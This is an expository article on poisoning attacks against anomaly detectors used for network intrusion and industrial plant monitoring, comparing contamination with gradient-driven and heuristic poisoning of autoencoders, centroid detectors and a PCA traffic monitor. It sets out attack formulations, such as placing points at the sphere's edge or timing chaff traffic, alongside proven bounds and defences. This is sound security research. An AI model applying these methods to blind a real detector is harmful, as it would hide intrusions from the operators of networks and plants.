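# Contamination and gradient-driven poisoning as threat models for anomaly detectors

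## How anomaly detectors are trained, and two ways of poisoning them

An anomaly detector is a model trained on data assumed to be normal. It scores new data by how far they depart from that norm. Network operators use such models on traffic to catch intrusions, and operators of water, energy and manufacturing plants use them on sensor readings to catch tampering with the physical process. Because the training data determine what counts as normal, anyone who can change them can change what the detector accepts. Poisoning is any change to training data meant to make the trained model fail.

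Researchers model the poisoner in two ways. In a contamination attack, the attacker adds existing attack records or random noise to the training data without computing their effect on the detector. In gradient-driven poisoning, the attacker computes how small changes to each poisoning point would alter the trained detector, then moves the points step by step in the direction that best serves the attack.

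### Learning from normal data

Detectors are trained on normal data alone because a plant or a network produces normal records all day, while attacks are scarce, varied and expensive to label. As Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, the detector therefore learns only a description of normal records, not a boundary between them and attacks. A bad record in the training data distorts that description.

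Detectors describe normal data in different ways. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into four families. Probabilistic models estimate the density of normal data and flag records in sparse regions. Distance-based models measure how far a record lies from normal data. One-class models draw a boundary around the normal data. Reconstruction models compress each record, rebuild it, and flag the records they rebuild poorly.

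Gradient-driven attacks on plant monitors usually target the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the difference between normal records and their reconstructions, usually measured as mean squared error. The network reconstructs records unlike its training data poorly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. If the training data contains attack records, training also adjusts the weights to reconstruct those.

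In the simplest case, a detector raises an alert when a score exceeds the detection threshold. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tries to poison a plant monitor with a stricter rule. The monitor records the largest error on any one sensor at each moment, and raises an alert only if every recorded error in a short window exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, errors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 trigger an alert, but errors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 do not. This rule prevents false alarms from brief spikes, but it also lets an attacker avoid an alert by keeping the largest error from exceeding the threshold at just one moment in each window.

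Choosing the threshold usually involves labelled attacks, even when training the detector did not. Ozbek and colleagues fit each detector to normal records, then pick the threshold that performs best on a separate labelled set. They keep that set clean, but concede that this may be optimistic, since whatever corrupts an archive may corrupt the calibration data too.

### Counting what a detector misses

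Two measures recur in this literature. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 records, 100 of them attacks, and the detector raises 80 alerts, of which 60 are right. It has caught 60 of the 100 attacks, so its recall is 0.60 and its false-negative rate (FNR), the share of real attacks that it misses, is 0.40. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 60/80, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

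F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Neither FNR nor F1 is enough on its own to judge a detector. A detector that raised an alert on all 1,000 records would have an FNR of zero, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If the original detector were tested on the same 900 normal records but only 10 attacks, it would still catch six in ten attacks and raise 20 false alarms, but its F1 would fall to 0.33. A drop in F1 within one dataset is therefore good evidence of damage, but a difference in F1 between two datasets may only reflect their different proportions of attacks.

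### Offline training and periodic retraining

When a team trains a detector offline, it assembles an archive once, fits the model and deploys it. Ozbek and colleagues describe two ways such an archive can be corrupted, neither of which requires the attacker to touch the running process. Records from an attack period can end up among the normal ones through missing labels, misaligned event windows or careless merging of exports. Stored normal values can also be changed by a faulty preprocessing step or a break-in at the historian, the server that keeps a plant's past readings.

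Attackers can also poison a detector through periodic retraining. Monitored signals change slowly as equipment and inputs change, which is called concept drift. A detector fitted to old data therefore becomes unreliable, so operators periodically refit it with new data. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) assume that operators retrain only on data that raised no alert. They argue that drift is gradual, so a sudden departure should not count as drift.

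This screening forces the attacker to get every poisoning record past the current detector. But each accepted record can shift the next version of the detector slightly, and that version may then accept a record that its predecessor would have flagged. An attacker with enough time can therefore poison the detector in small steps. This is not possible with an offline archive, because the detector is fitted only once.

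### Missed intrusions and unusable detectors

Taxonomies of such attacks predate current neural detectors. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues) presents an early one for learning systems of the kind used in intrusion detection and spam filtering. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes integrity attacks, which get intrusions classified as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. Most later work uses this distinction. For anomaly detectors, Kravchik and Shabtai narrow availability attacks to those that cause a flood of false alarms on valid data. An attacker planning an intrusion wants operators to keep trusting the detector, and so needs to avoid a burst of false alarms that would lead them to look for the cause.

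Huang and colleagues also place attacks on a scale from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attacker cares about a few particular records, while an indiscriminate attacker accepts any error of the right type. In the example above, suppose that five of the 100 attacks are of the poisoner's chosen type and that the detector used to catch all five. A fully successful targeted attack hides those five and raises the FNR from 0.40 to 0.45, which an evaluator could easily mistake for noise. Researchers who study contamination mostly report F1 or FNR over a whole test set. The natural measure for gradient-driven poisoning is whether one planned attack gets through, and results on one measure can't be converted to the other.

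### The contamination attack, formally

Ozbek and colleagues state the contamination model precisely. Let D be the clean training set of N normal records and A a pool of attack records. The attacker has a budget p, a share of the clean set's size, and may add or alter k records, where k is pN rounded down. In the plainest version the attacker draws a set S at random from A, of size k or as many as A holds, and the detector trains on

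D ∪ S

The records in S keep their original values. Nobody has to falsify their labels either, because normal-only training treats every record in the training set as normal.

The budget is a percentage of the clean records, so the poison's share of the full training set is smaller. With 1,000 clean records and a budget of 10%, the attacker adds 100 records, which make up 9.09% of the resulting 1,100.

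The noise version leaves the number of records at N. The attacker picks k records from D and replaces each record x with

x̃ = clip(x + z ⊙ σ)

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each feature (a measured quantity, such as a tank level), z is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A typical disturbance is therefore about 15% of a feature's standard deviation. All features have been scaled to the range from 0 to 1, and clipping moves any result outside that range to its nearest edge. In this version, a budget of 10% means that 10% of the training records carry noise, so the same budget does not give the same share of poisoned records in both versions.

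Huang and colleagues had already distinguished two general forms of write access, meaning what an attacker can add to or alter in the training data. In their insertion model the attacker controls a few records completely, while in their alteration model the attacker can change any record, but only to a limited degree. Random injection fits the insertion model. The noise attack combines features of both, since it limits the number of records and the typical size of the change.

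### Gradient-driven poisoning, formally

The gradient-driven attacker starts from a goal and works back to the data. Write a for the attack that the poisoner intends to carry out later, for instance a sequence of false readings that report a low water level while the tank overflows. Write P for the set of poisoning points, w for the detector's weights, and D for the clean training data as before. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai pose the problem on two levels:

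choose P to minimise L_attack(a, w*)

where w* is the w that minimises L_train(D ∪ P, w)

The lower line is ordinary training. L_train measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds its training data, and w* is the set of weights that training produces when those data include P. The upper line is the attacker's goal. L_attack measures how badly the trained detector rebuilds the planned attack, and the attacker wants this error to be small because a small error gives a low anomaly score. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose outer goal depends on the result of an inner one.

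P affects L_attack only through w*, so the attacker cannot judge a candidate P without working out what w* training on it would produce. L_attack also differs slightly from the attacker's actual goal. It sums squared errors, while the alert depends on the largest error on a single sensor across a window, so the attacker still has to check the finished poison against the real detection rule.

Kravchik and colleagues add two conditions. With g for the detector's score and τ for its threshold, they require

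g(P, w*) ≤ τ and g(V, w*) ≤ τ

where V is a set of clean normal data held back from training. The first condition keeps the poison itself from raising alerts, and the second keeps normal operation from doing so. This makes the problem an integrity attack with availability damage expressly ruled out. The survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, shows how little has to change for the opposite goal: keep the inner problem, and have the attacker maximise the model's error on clean data.

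The attacker can use gradients to solve this problem. They compute how L_attack would respond to a small change in each poisoning point, which means following the effect back through the training steps, and shift the points accordingly. Kravchik and colleagues also use an interpolation-based method for the same bilevel problem, so "gradient-driven" describes how the attacker searches for a solution rather than the problem itself.

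D ∪ S and D ∪ P both add records to the training data, but the attacker chooses the added set differently. If both attackers may add the same number of records, under the same restrictions and with the same goal, then S is one of the candidates for P, and an exact solution of the bilevel problem must do at least as well as S. Under these conditions, the damage from contamination is a lower bound on the worst-case damage. But real attack records may well violate the requirement that the poison raise no alert, in which case S is not a candidate. Practical methods also don't find exact solutions. Cinà and colleagues report that the shape of the loss can make gradient-based searches slower and less effective.

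### Access, knowledge and optimisation

The terms "contamination" and "gradient-driven" each combine assumptions about what the attacker can write, what the attacker knows, and whether the attacker optimises. The general taxonomies separate these assumptions. Huang and colleagues distinguish the attacker's capabilities from their knowledge, Cinà and colleagues add goal and strategy, and the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists goals, capabilities and knowledge separately.

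*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the conventional scale for classifying attackers by what they know of the model and its data. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the training set. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, such as the architecture or some of the data. A black-box attacker knows none of it and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. However, Cinà and colleagues observe that many attacks described as black-box assume partial knowledge. In these attacks, the attacker gathers similar data, trains a surrogate (a stand-in for the victim's model), optimises the poison against it without white-box access to the target, and hopes that the poison transfers.

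How much knowledge to grant the attacker is a matter of judgement. Huang and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They are more willing to assume that the training data stay private, and they warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker is overly pessimistic. Kravchik and colleagues still assume full knowledge, including the learned weights and the retraining frequency, because they argue that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial plants.

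Their attacker has far more limited write access. It falsifies the readings of some sensors, and the plant's controller receives the same false values as the detector, so the poison may disturb the process when it is meant to go unnoticed. Ozbek and colleagues assume an attacker with less knowledge but more write access. This grey-box attacker knows the features and the general pipeline, and can add real attack records directly to the archive, up to 10% of its clean size. Because the two attackers differ in both knowledge and access, any difference in the harm they do may have little to do with gradients.

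More access can also make up for missing knowledge. Kravchik and colleagues note that an attacker who does not know when retraining happens can inject the poison repeatedly, or estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and space the injections further apart than that.

Heuristic attacks fall between injecting random records and computing poison with gradients. The attacker chooses or builds the poison by a rule aimed at a goal, without using gradients. One strategy in Ozbek and colleagues' comparison is heuristic, although they group it with contamination. The attacker averages the clean records, measures the distance of every available attack record from that average, and inserts the k nearest. The records are real and unaltered, and the calculation doesn't involve a detector. But the rule is meant to add attacks that look broadly normal, and it requires knowledge of the clean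 data, which random injection does not. Zhao and colleagues say heuristics need little computation but are often less effective for precisely targeted attacks. This is at most a tendency, since Cinà and colleagues cite a simple heuristic that achieved notable results against linear classifiers with less computation than gradient methods.

### An unsettled word

Researchers disagree on what "contamination" means. Huang and colleagues use it for an adversary's deliberate corruption of the data. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) treat data poisoning and data contamination as synonyms. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024), by much the same group, defines contamination in its abstract as the inadvertent inclusion of attack data, but a page later lists deliberate injection by adversaries among its causes. Ozbek and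 colleagues use "poisoning" as the general term and contrast contamination with gradient-driven methods.

An advantage of the last usage is that a reader can check from the method whether anyone calculated the records' effect on the detector. Intent can't be determined from the training set, and the same 100 attack records do the same harm whether an intruder planted them or an engineer merged the wrong file. Intent still matters for the threat model, because only a deliberate attacker has a budget and can adapt when the defender changes the rules.

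"Contamination" has another meaning in PyOD, a library of anomaly detectors that Ozbek and colleagues use. There it is a setting for the user's estimate of the share of outliers in the data. Ozbek and colleagues fix it at 0.05 where it applies, whatever the attacker's budget, and caution against confusing the setting with the budget.

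## A detector that measures distance from an average

One of the simplest anomaly detectors averages its training data and flags any new reading too far from that average. With several features, the accepted readings fill a sphere around the average, so researchers call it a centroid or hypersphere detector. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) reports that engineers have used it on network traffic, wireless sensor networks and jet engine vibration. Training the detector and working out the effect of a poisoned record each take one line of arithmetic, so researchers have been able to prove how much a poisoner can achieve and under what conditions.

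### Hiding a single reading

Suppose a detector holds 100 readings with a mean of 0 and accepts any new reading within 3 of the mean. The attacker plans an intrusion that will produce a reading of 5. Training does not change the accepted distance, so the attacker has to raise the mean to 2. The detector will then accept anything from −1 to 5.

Assume that the attacker can add records to the training data and that nobody checks them. In a contamination attack, the attacker has recordings of the intrusion and inserts copies of them. After i copies the mean is

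5i / (100 + i)

which first reaches 2 at i = 67. The attacker therefore needs a budget of 67% of the clean data. A mixed pool of attack records could do much less, because readings of 5 and −5 in equal numbers cancel out and leave the mean at 0.

An attacker who calculates the effect of each record needs only one. Adding a reading x to m readings with mean c gives a new mean of

c′ = (mc + x) / (m + 1)

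The gradient of c′ with respect to x is 1/(m + 1), which is positive and does not depend on x, so every gradient step raises both x and the mean. With m = 100 and c = 0, the attacker can stop at x = 202, where the mean reaches 202/101 = 2. This is the easiest form of the bilevel problem, because a single formula gives the result of training.

### Training only on accepted readings

Now suppose the detector refits after every new reading, but only on readings it has accepted, much as Kravchik and Shabtai assume for plant monitors. It rejects the reading of 202 and every copy of the reading of 5, so the contamination attacker can use only attack records that the detector already misses. If some of these read 2.5, the attacker needs 400 copies of them to bring the mean to 2.

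The gradient is the same as before, but x can no longer exceed c + 3. Gradient steps therefore push x up to that limit and no further. The first poisoning point lies at 3 and raises the mean by 3/101, or about 0.03. The limit rises by the same amount, so the next point lies at about 3.03 and raises the mean by 3/102. After i points the mean is

3/101 + 3/102 + … + 3/(100 + i)

This sum passes 2 at i = 96. The detector accepts all 96 points, the last at about 4.996, and then accepts the intrusion.

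Screening increases the number of records the calculated attack needs from 1 to 96, and makes copies of the intrusion useless. The attacker still does not need to compute a gradient, because the heuristic of always sending the highest reading that passes selects the same 96 points.

The same placement is still the attacker's best choice when each reading has many features. The gradient of the squared distance between the mean and the target lies along the line joining them, so the attacker places each point where that line leaves the sphere. Kloft and Laskov prove that no other accepted point moves the mean further towards the target in one step.

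### Fewer refits

An attacker may have to insert several points between refits. If the example detector refits only once, every poisoning point must lie at 3 or below, and the attacker needs 200 of them to raise the mean to 2. With two refits, the attacker needs 125 points: 50 at 3 to raise the mean to 1, then 75 at 4 to raise it to 2.

Barreno and colleagues show that the attacker does best when the training set grows by the same factor at each refit, as it does here from 100 to 150 to 225. A large first batch moves the mean a long way, but it also enlarges the training set, which makes the mean harder to move later. They also show that the mean cannot move farther than the accepted distance in one refit. A detector that refits rarely is therefore harder to poison, but slower to follow legitimate changes in the data.

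### A training set that only grows

The detector in the example keeps every reading it has ever accepted. According to Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Nelson (2005) and Nelson and Joseph (2006) were the first to analyse attacks on a detector with a mean at its centre and a fixed radius. Write n for the number of clean readings at the start and d for the distance that the mean has to move, measured in radii. The number of poisoning points, i, must then satisfy

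i ≥ n(e^d − 1)

In the example d is 2/3, so the bound is 94.8, just below the 96 points that the attack takes.

The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the mean must move, because each new point counts for less in a larger training set. To hide a reading of 12, the attacker must move the mean by three radii, which takes at least 1,909 points. A reading of 18 requires a move of five radii and at least 14,742 points. These minimums hold even for an attacker who supplies every new reading and knows the detector's state throughout.

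Kloft and Laskov call this result optimistic, but object that such a detector would be of little use. Legitimate readings lose influence at the same rate as poisoned ones. Once the training set holds 10,000 readings, a new reading moves the mean by only a ten-thousandth of the distance between them. The detector can therefore hardly adjust when normal behaviour changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

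### Sliding windows

A detector can stay adaptable by keeping a fixed number of readings, n, and discarding one whenever it accepts another. Kloft and Laskov compare four rules for choosing what to discard. Oldest-out drops the oldest reading, random-out drops one at random, and nearest-out drops the one most similar to the new reading. Average-out subtracts the current mean instead of a reading, so the detector needs to store only the mean.

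With average-out the new mean is c + (x − c)/n. A point at the edge of the sphere is always one radius from the mean, so each point moves the mean by exactly 1/n of a radius, and after i points

d = i/n

In the example, every poisoning point now raises the mean by 0.03, and the attacker needs 67 points instead of 96. The difference is much larger for distant targets. A target reading of 12 takes 300 points instead of at least 1,909, and a reading of 18 takes 500 instead of at least 14,742.

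Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove, in an earlier version of the paper under the same title, that random-out gives the attacker the same rate on average. They treat oldest-out similarly, because the attacker's choice of point does not affect which reading the detector drops. A larger window slows the attack under all these rules, but only in proportion to its size.

Nearest-out looks safer because a new point replaces the stored reading closest to it. If the window in the example holds a reading of 2.8, a poisoning point at 3 replaces it and raises the mean by only 0.002. The attacker has to find a point that is far along the attack direction and far from the reading it will replace. Kloft and Laskov do this by dividing the sphere into cells, one for each stored reading, so that a new point in a cell replaces that cell's reading. They solve a small optimisation problem in each cell and insert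 the best point overall. The attacker must also replace some readings early, because once the sphere has moved completely out of a cell, no accepted point can replace that cell's reading, which stays in the window and holds the mean back.

They simulated this attack on windows of 100 random points with between 2 and 100 features. They inserted 500 poisoning points and averaged the results over ten runs. The mean moved at a steady rate in every case. With few features, nearest-out did about as well as a training set that only grows. With many features, it was less secure than average-out. In many dimensions, even the nearest stored point tends to be far away, so replacing it moves the mean a long way. Nearest-out therefore helps least with data such as network traffic, which detectors usually describe by many features.

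### Sharing the stream with honest traffic

So far the attacker has supplied every new reading. On a working network most traffic comes from other people, and their readings pull the mean back. Let v be the share of new readings that are hostile, and let the honest ones average 0, as the original training data did. When the mean is at c, a hostile reading lies at c + 3, so the average new reading is v(c + 3). The mean stops moving when it equals this average, which happens at

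c = 3v / (1 − v)

With v at 0.3, the mean stops rising near 1.29, and the detector will still reject a reading of 5 even after years of attack. To raise this limit to 2, the attacker needs v = 0.4.

Kloft and Laskov's published bound gives the same answer. They show that an attacker who wants to move the mean by d radii needs a share of at least

v ≥ d / (1 + d)

and putting in 2/3 for d gives 0.4. This is a stronger guarantee than the exponential one, because below the required share no number of poisoning points is expected to be enough. The detector also keeps its ability to adapt, since the bound applies to a sliding window.

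Their full formula includes the speed of the attack. For average-out, the expected displacement after i new readings, honest and hostile together, is

(1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i) × v/(1 − v)

If half of the traffic is hostile and the window holds 100 readings, the expected mean reaches 2 after 220 readings, about 110 of them hostile.

The ceiling applies to the mean's expected position, but its actual position also varies by chance. With a window of 100 and v at 0.4, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of about 0.38 on the example's scale. An attacker with somewhat less than the required share could therefore succeed by chance. Larger windows reduce this risk. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 and 5% hostile traffic, the mean stayed close to the predicted curve over 500,000 readings.

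### Limiting false alarms

The calculation above also assumes that the detector accepts every honest reading throughout the attack, which depends on how the honest readings are spread. Once the mean has reached 2, the detector rejects anything below −1. If all honest readings lie between −1 and 1, it still accepts them all. If they are spread evenly between −3 and 3, it rejects the lowest third, which would have pulled the mean back the most.

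This makes the attack much cheaper. With evenly spread readings and the mean at c, the detector accepts a share (6 − c)/6 of the honest readings, and the accepted ones average c/2. The mean then stops moving where

3v = (1 − v) × c(6 − c)/12

For c = 2 this gives v = 2/11. The attacker needs about 18% of the traffic instead of 40%.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate, the share of honest readings that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier, safe state of the detector. In the 2010 version the operator also switches off updates for a time. Under this rule they prove that the expected displacement, in radii, cannot exceed

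(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v = 0.4 and α = 0.005, this ceiling is 0.675 radii, compared with 0.667 when the detector accepts all honest readings, so the limit on false alarms almost restores the original guarantee. The proof requires honest data to be symmetric about the starting mean along the attack direction, so that restoring the safe state does not help the attacker.

In the evenly spread example, the rule stops the attack long before that ceiling, because the false-alarm rate is c/6 and reaches 0.5% when the mean has moved by only 0.03. If honest readings lie between −1 and 1, however, the mean can move as far as 2 without causing a false alarm. The rule then never takes effect, and only the limit on the attacker's share of the traffic protects the detector.

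### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on ten days of web requests recorded at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random as normal data. For the intrusions, they used 69 instances of 20 exploits from the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit. An exploit is an input that makes a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences in it, which gives more than 16 million possible features. Without poisoning, the detector separated exploits from normal requests well, scoring 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of detection at false-alarm rates below 1%.

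Kloft and Laskov first gave the attacker control of all new traffic. The detector used nearest-out with a window of 250 requests and a radius that gave a 0.1% false-alarm rate on the training data. To get the exploits accepted, the attacker had to insert roughly 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the window size. The mean moved at about half the rate predicted for average-out. They attribute this to the approximations needed to build poison for real byte sequences.

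Those approximations arise because the best poisoning point is a list of feature values that might not match any request exactly. Kloft and Laskov suggest joining pieces of normal requests in suitable proportions and placing the result in the body of a GET request, where the server ignores it. These requests can be long, which makes them conspicuous.

For an attacker with limited control, they calculated the share of traffic that each exploit would require. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the sphere, much closer than the 0.667 of the worked example. The required shares were correspondingly low, from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated attacks for the nearest and the farthest exploit against a detector using average-out:

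| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere (radii) | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions fall within a narrow range in both cases, so the bound is close to the real limit for this data. The protection it offers depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating such a share of traffic would be very expensive on a highly visible site. But the site they recorded received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker there would need only about 840 extra requests a day for the nearest exploit and 2,600, or one every 33 seconds, for the farthest.

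They also looked for a workable limit on false alarms. If the limit is too low, the detector will keep shutting off its own updates, and if it is too high, an attack can pass unnoticed. They mixed poison into normal traffic, recorded the highest false-alarm rate over 10,000 steps, and settled on 0.5%. They measured the rate on 500 normal requests held back from training, so 0.5% is only two or three requests. In practice, they recommend storing new data, perhaps for 24 hours, and training on it only once there is enough to estimate the rate with confidence.

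Kloft and Laskov's proofs and mixed-traffic tests don't cover changes in the honest data. They assume that honest readings keep averaging the starting mean, and in the simulations they drew normal requests repeatedly from a fixed set of 500. On a live network, honest drift would move the mean, as poisoning does, and could also raise the false-alarm rate. An operator who then restored the old state would undo a legitimate update.

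### What the attacker knows

All these results assume a white-box attacker. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state. Kloft and Laskov's attacker knows the training data and has precise knowledge of the trained model throughout the attack, but can only add new records, not alter or delete stored ones.

Kloft and Laskov defend the assumption about what the attacker knows by pointing out that an attacker who eavesdrops on the protected application sees roughly the same normal data as the detector. With average-out, the attacker needs to know little more than the centre and the radius. Wang (2026), in *Securing Machine Learning*, describes a way to recover both from a detector's accept-or-reject answers alone. With nearest-out, the attacker has to know every reading in the window to work out which one a new point will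 replace.

The ceilings for limited traffic also hold for an attacker who is not fully informed, because an attacker who knows less cannot achieve more. The low counts under full control assume that the attacker knows where the edge of the sphere is. An attacker who misjudges it will send some points that the detector rejects and others that move the mean less than they could, and will need more than 67 attempts to hide a reading of 5.

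## A traffic monitor attacked with three levels of knowledge

A centroid detector accepts any reading within a fixed distance of an average, in any direction. This works rather badly for traffic on a backbone network, the long-distance links that join an internet provider's sites. Load on most links rises by day and falls at night, so a reading far from the average can be normal if the links moved together. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) proposed a detector that learns the directions in which normal traffic varies and flags traffic that departs from them. To poison it, an attacker has to change how the traffic varies.

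*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), a two-page abstract, reported initial results for such an attack. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a defence, and *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes the attacks, experiments and defence at length. The study compares three attackers who want to hide the same later intrusion but know different amounts about the traffic.

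### Traffic outside the main components

The experiments used traffic from Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 sites. A flow is all the traffic that enters the network at one site and leaves at another, or at the same one, so Abilene had 144 flows. An operator wants to know when a flow becomes abnormally large, for instance because of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic.

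Routers readily report the total traffic on each link, but not the traffic of each flow. Abilene had 54 links, counting both directions between sites and the connections into and out of each site. Every five minutes the detector received a list x of 54 traffic volumes, one per link. If a flow grows by δ, the list becomes x + δr, where r has a 1 for each link on the flow's route and a 0 elsewhere.

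The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA). Training subtracts each link's average and finds the direction in which the remaining data have the greatest variance, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. On Abilene, four components captured most of the variance in all 54 links.

The detector then splits each new reading into a part that lies along these components and a remainder, called the residual. It raises an alert when

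‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖² > Q

Here c is the list of averages, the columns of V are the four components, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by VVᵀ gives the part along the components, so I − VVᵀ leaves the residual. Q is the detection threshold, which in the original design is based on the assumption that residuals follow a normal distribution. Nelson assumes that the operator retrains the detector every week.

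### Turning a component towards a flow

In this example, a network has two links and its detector has one component. Traffic on link 1 is 10 units above its average in busy hours and 10 below it in quiet hours. Traffic on link 2 rises and falls at the same times, but by only 1 unit from its average. The component therefore points almost exactly along link 1. If an attacker later floods a flow that uses only link 2, each unit of attack traffic adds 0.995 units to the residual, a number Nelson calls the flow's residual rate.

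Suppose the attacker first sends 18 extra units over link 2 in every busy hour and none in quiet hours. Traffic on link 2 now varies by 10 units either side of its mean, as it does on link 1. The component turns to the diagonal between the two links, and the residual rate falls to 1/√2, or 0.71. With 58 extra units in busy hours, traffic on link 2 varies by 30 units either side of its mean, and the rate falls to 0.32. A flood of 100 units would then contribute 32 units to the residual.

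Researchers call this extra traffic chaff. Its timing matters as much as its volume. Sending 9 units every hour would use as much chaff as sending 18 in each busy hour, but would achieve nothing. Steady chaff raises link 2's average, which PCA subtracts, and leaves its variance unchanged.

On clean Abilene data, 99% of flows had a median residual rate above 1. Rates can exceed 1 because a flow uses 4.5 links on average, so one unit of flow traffic adds several units of link traffic. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which were already close to the main components. An attacker could flood those two without poisoning, but would need chaff to hide an attack on most of the others.

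### What the attacker may add

The basic attacker controls a router at one site, or customers' machines that send traffic through it. The attacker can add chaff to the flow they plan to flood, but cannot delay or remove other traffic. Nelson also rules out falsified traffic reports, because a mismatch with neighbouring sites could expose the compromised router. Huang and colleagues treat this as a case of their alteration model. The attacker cannot insert a new training record because each record covers a fixed five minutes, and every record they change also includes other users' traffic.

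The budget is the percentage by which chaff raises average traffic on the links along the target flow. A small percentage of link traffic can be large compared with the flow itself. With 144 flows using 4.5 links each, an average link carries 12 flows. If they were all the same size, 10% of a link's traffic would be more than the volume of one flow. Actual flows are very unequal, and for a small one the same chaff would be many times its normal traffic. The operator does not see this directly because the detector receives only link totals.

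### Three rules for sending chaff

The uninformed attacker observes nothing and decides at random in each interval whether to send a fixed amount of chaff. In the two-link example, sending 18 units in a random half of the hours lowers the residual rate only to 0.91, compared with 0.71 when the attacker sends them in busy hours. Random chaff makes link 2 vary more without making the two links vary together.

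The locally informed attacker watches the traffic entering the network at the compromised site and sends more chaff the busier that link is. Nelson calls the rule Add-More-If-Bigger. With x(t) for the link's current traffic, the chaff in interval t is

a(t) = max(0, x(t) − α)^θ

where α is a cut-off, typically the average traffic, and θ controls the strength of the attack. With α at 100 and θ at 1.5, a reading of 104 prompts 8 units of chaff, a reading of 109 prompts 27, and anything below 100 prompts none. This attacker needs no view of other links and no forecast, since current traffic on one link is enough.

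The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and may inject chaff anywhere. Nelson says that nobody could have these powers and includes them to find the limits of the method. Let X be the week's clean training data, A the chaff on each link in each interval, B the limit on total chaff, and x̃ the traffic at the moment of the planned flood. The attacker's problem is

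choose A to maximise δ

where the detector trained on X + A raises no alert at x̃ + δr

with A ≥ 0 and total chaff at most B.

Nelson could not solve this bilevel problem directly and replaced it with an easier one. If the main components all carry equal variance and the others carry none, the attacker can instead maximise

‖(X + A)r‖²

under the same limits on A, with each link's average already subtracted from X. Nelson acknowledges that the assumption of equal variance fails in practice, although a small number of components does dominate published traffic data. The attacker solves the easier problem by taking a step along the gradient, moving the result back within the limits on chaff, and repeating.

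The gradient is zero for any link that the target flow does not use. For a link on the flow's route, it is twice the combined traffic on all the route's links in that interval, including chaff and measured relative to the averages. The attacker therefore sends chaff only along the target flow, and sends more when the route is busy. The calculation does not support another plan that Nelson says one might have expected, in which the attacker poisons a very large flow that dominates the components and then floods another flow that shares some of its links. Being able to inject chaff anywhere gives the attacker no advantage in this version of the problem, and the locally informed attacker's simple rule already roughly matches the strategy given by the gradient.

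Random chaff is contamination by noise, though the attacker directs it at a chosen flow. Add-More-If-Bigger is a heuristic attack. The globally informed attack is optimised, but in a simplified form of gradient-driven poisoning. Nelson's assumption removes training from the objective, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient through training.

### Evasion at equal volume

Nelson trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. The clean detector missed the fewest attacks on these weeks, so the choice favoured the defender. To simulate a flood, Nelson set one flow's volume in one five-minute interval to a large fixed value, and repeated this for each of the 144 flows in each of the week's 2,016 intervals. In the poisoning trials, the attacker added chaff to one flow at a time and then flooded that flow. The FNR is an average over all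 these floods.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of them. Chaff that raised average link traffic by 10% had these effects:

| Attacker | Must observe | Method | FNR at 10% chaff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing | Noise | Lowest of the three |
| Locally informed | Current traffic on one link | Heuristic | 28% |
| Globally informed | Traffic on all links, including future traffic | Optimised | 38% |

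Knowing the current traffic on a single link thus gave the attacker most of the benefit of the optimised attack. The remaining ten-point gap reflects both knowledge and optimisation, because the globally informed attacker optimises while the locally informed one follows a fixed rule. At about 30% chaff, the optimised attack got more than 90% of floods past the detector, but Nelson thinks that much added traffic would probably draw attention.

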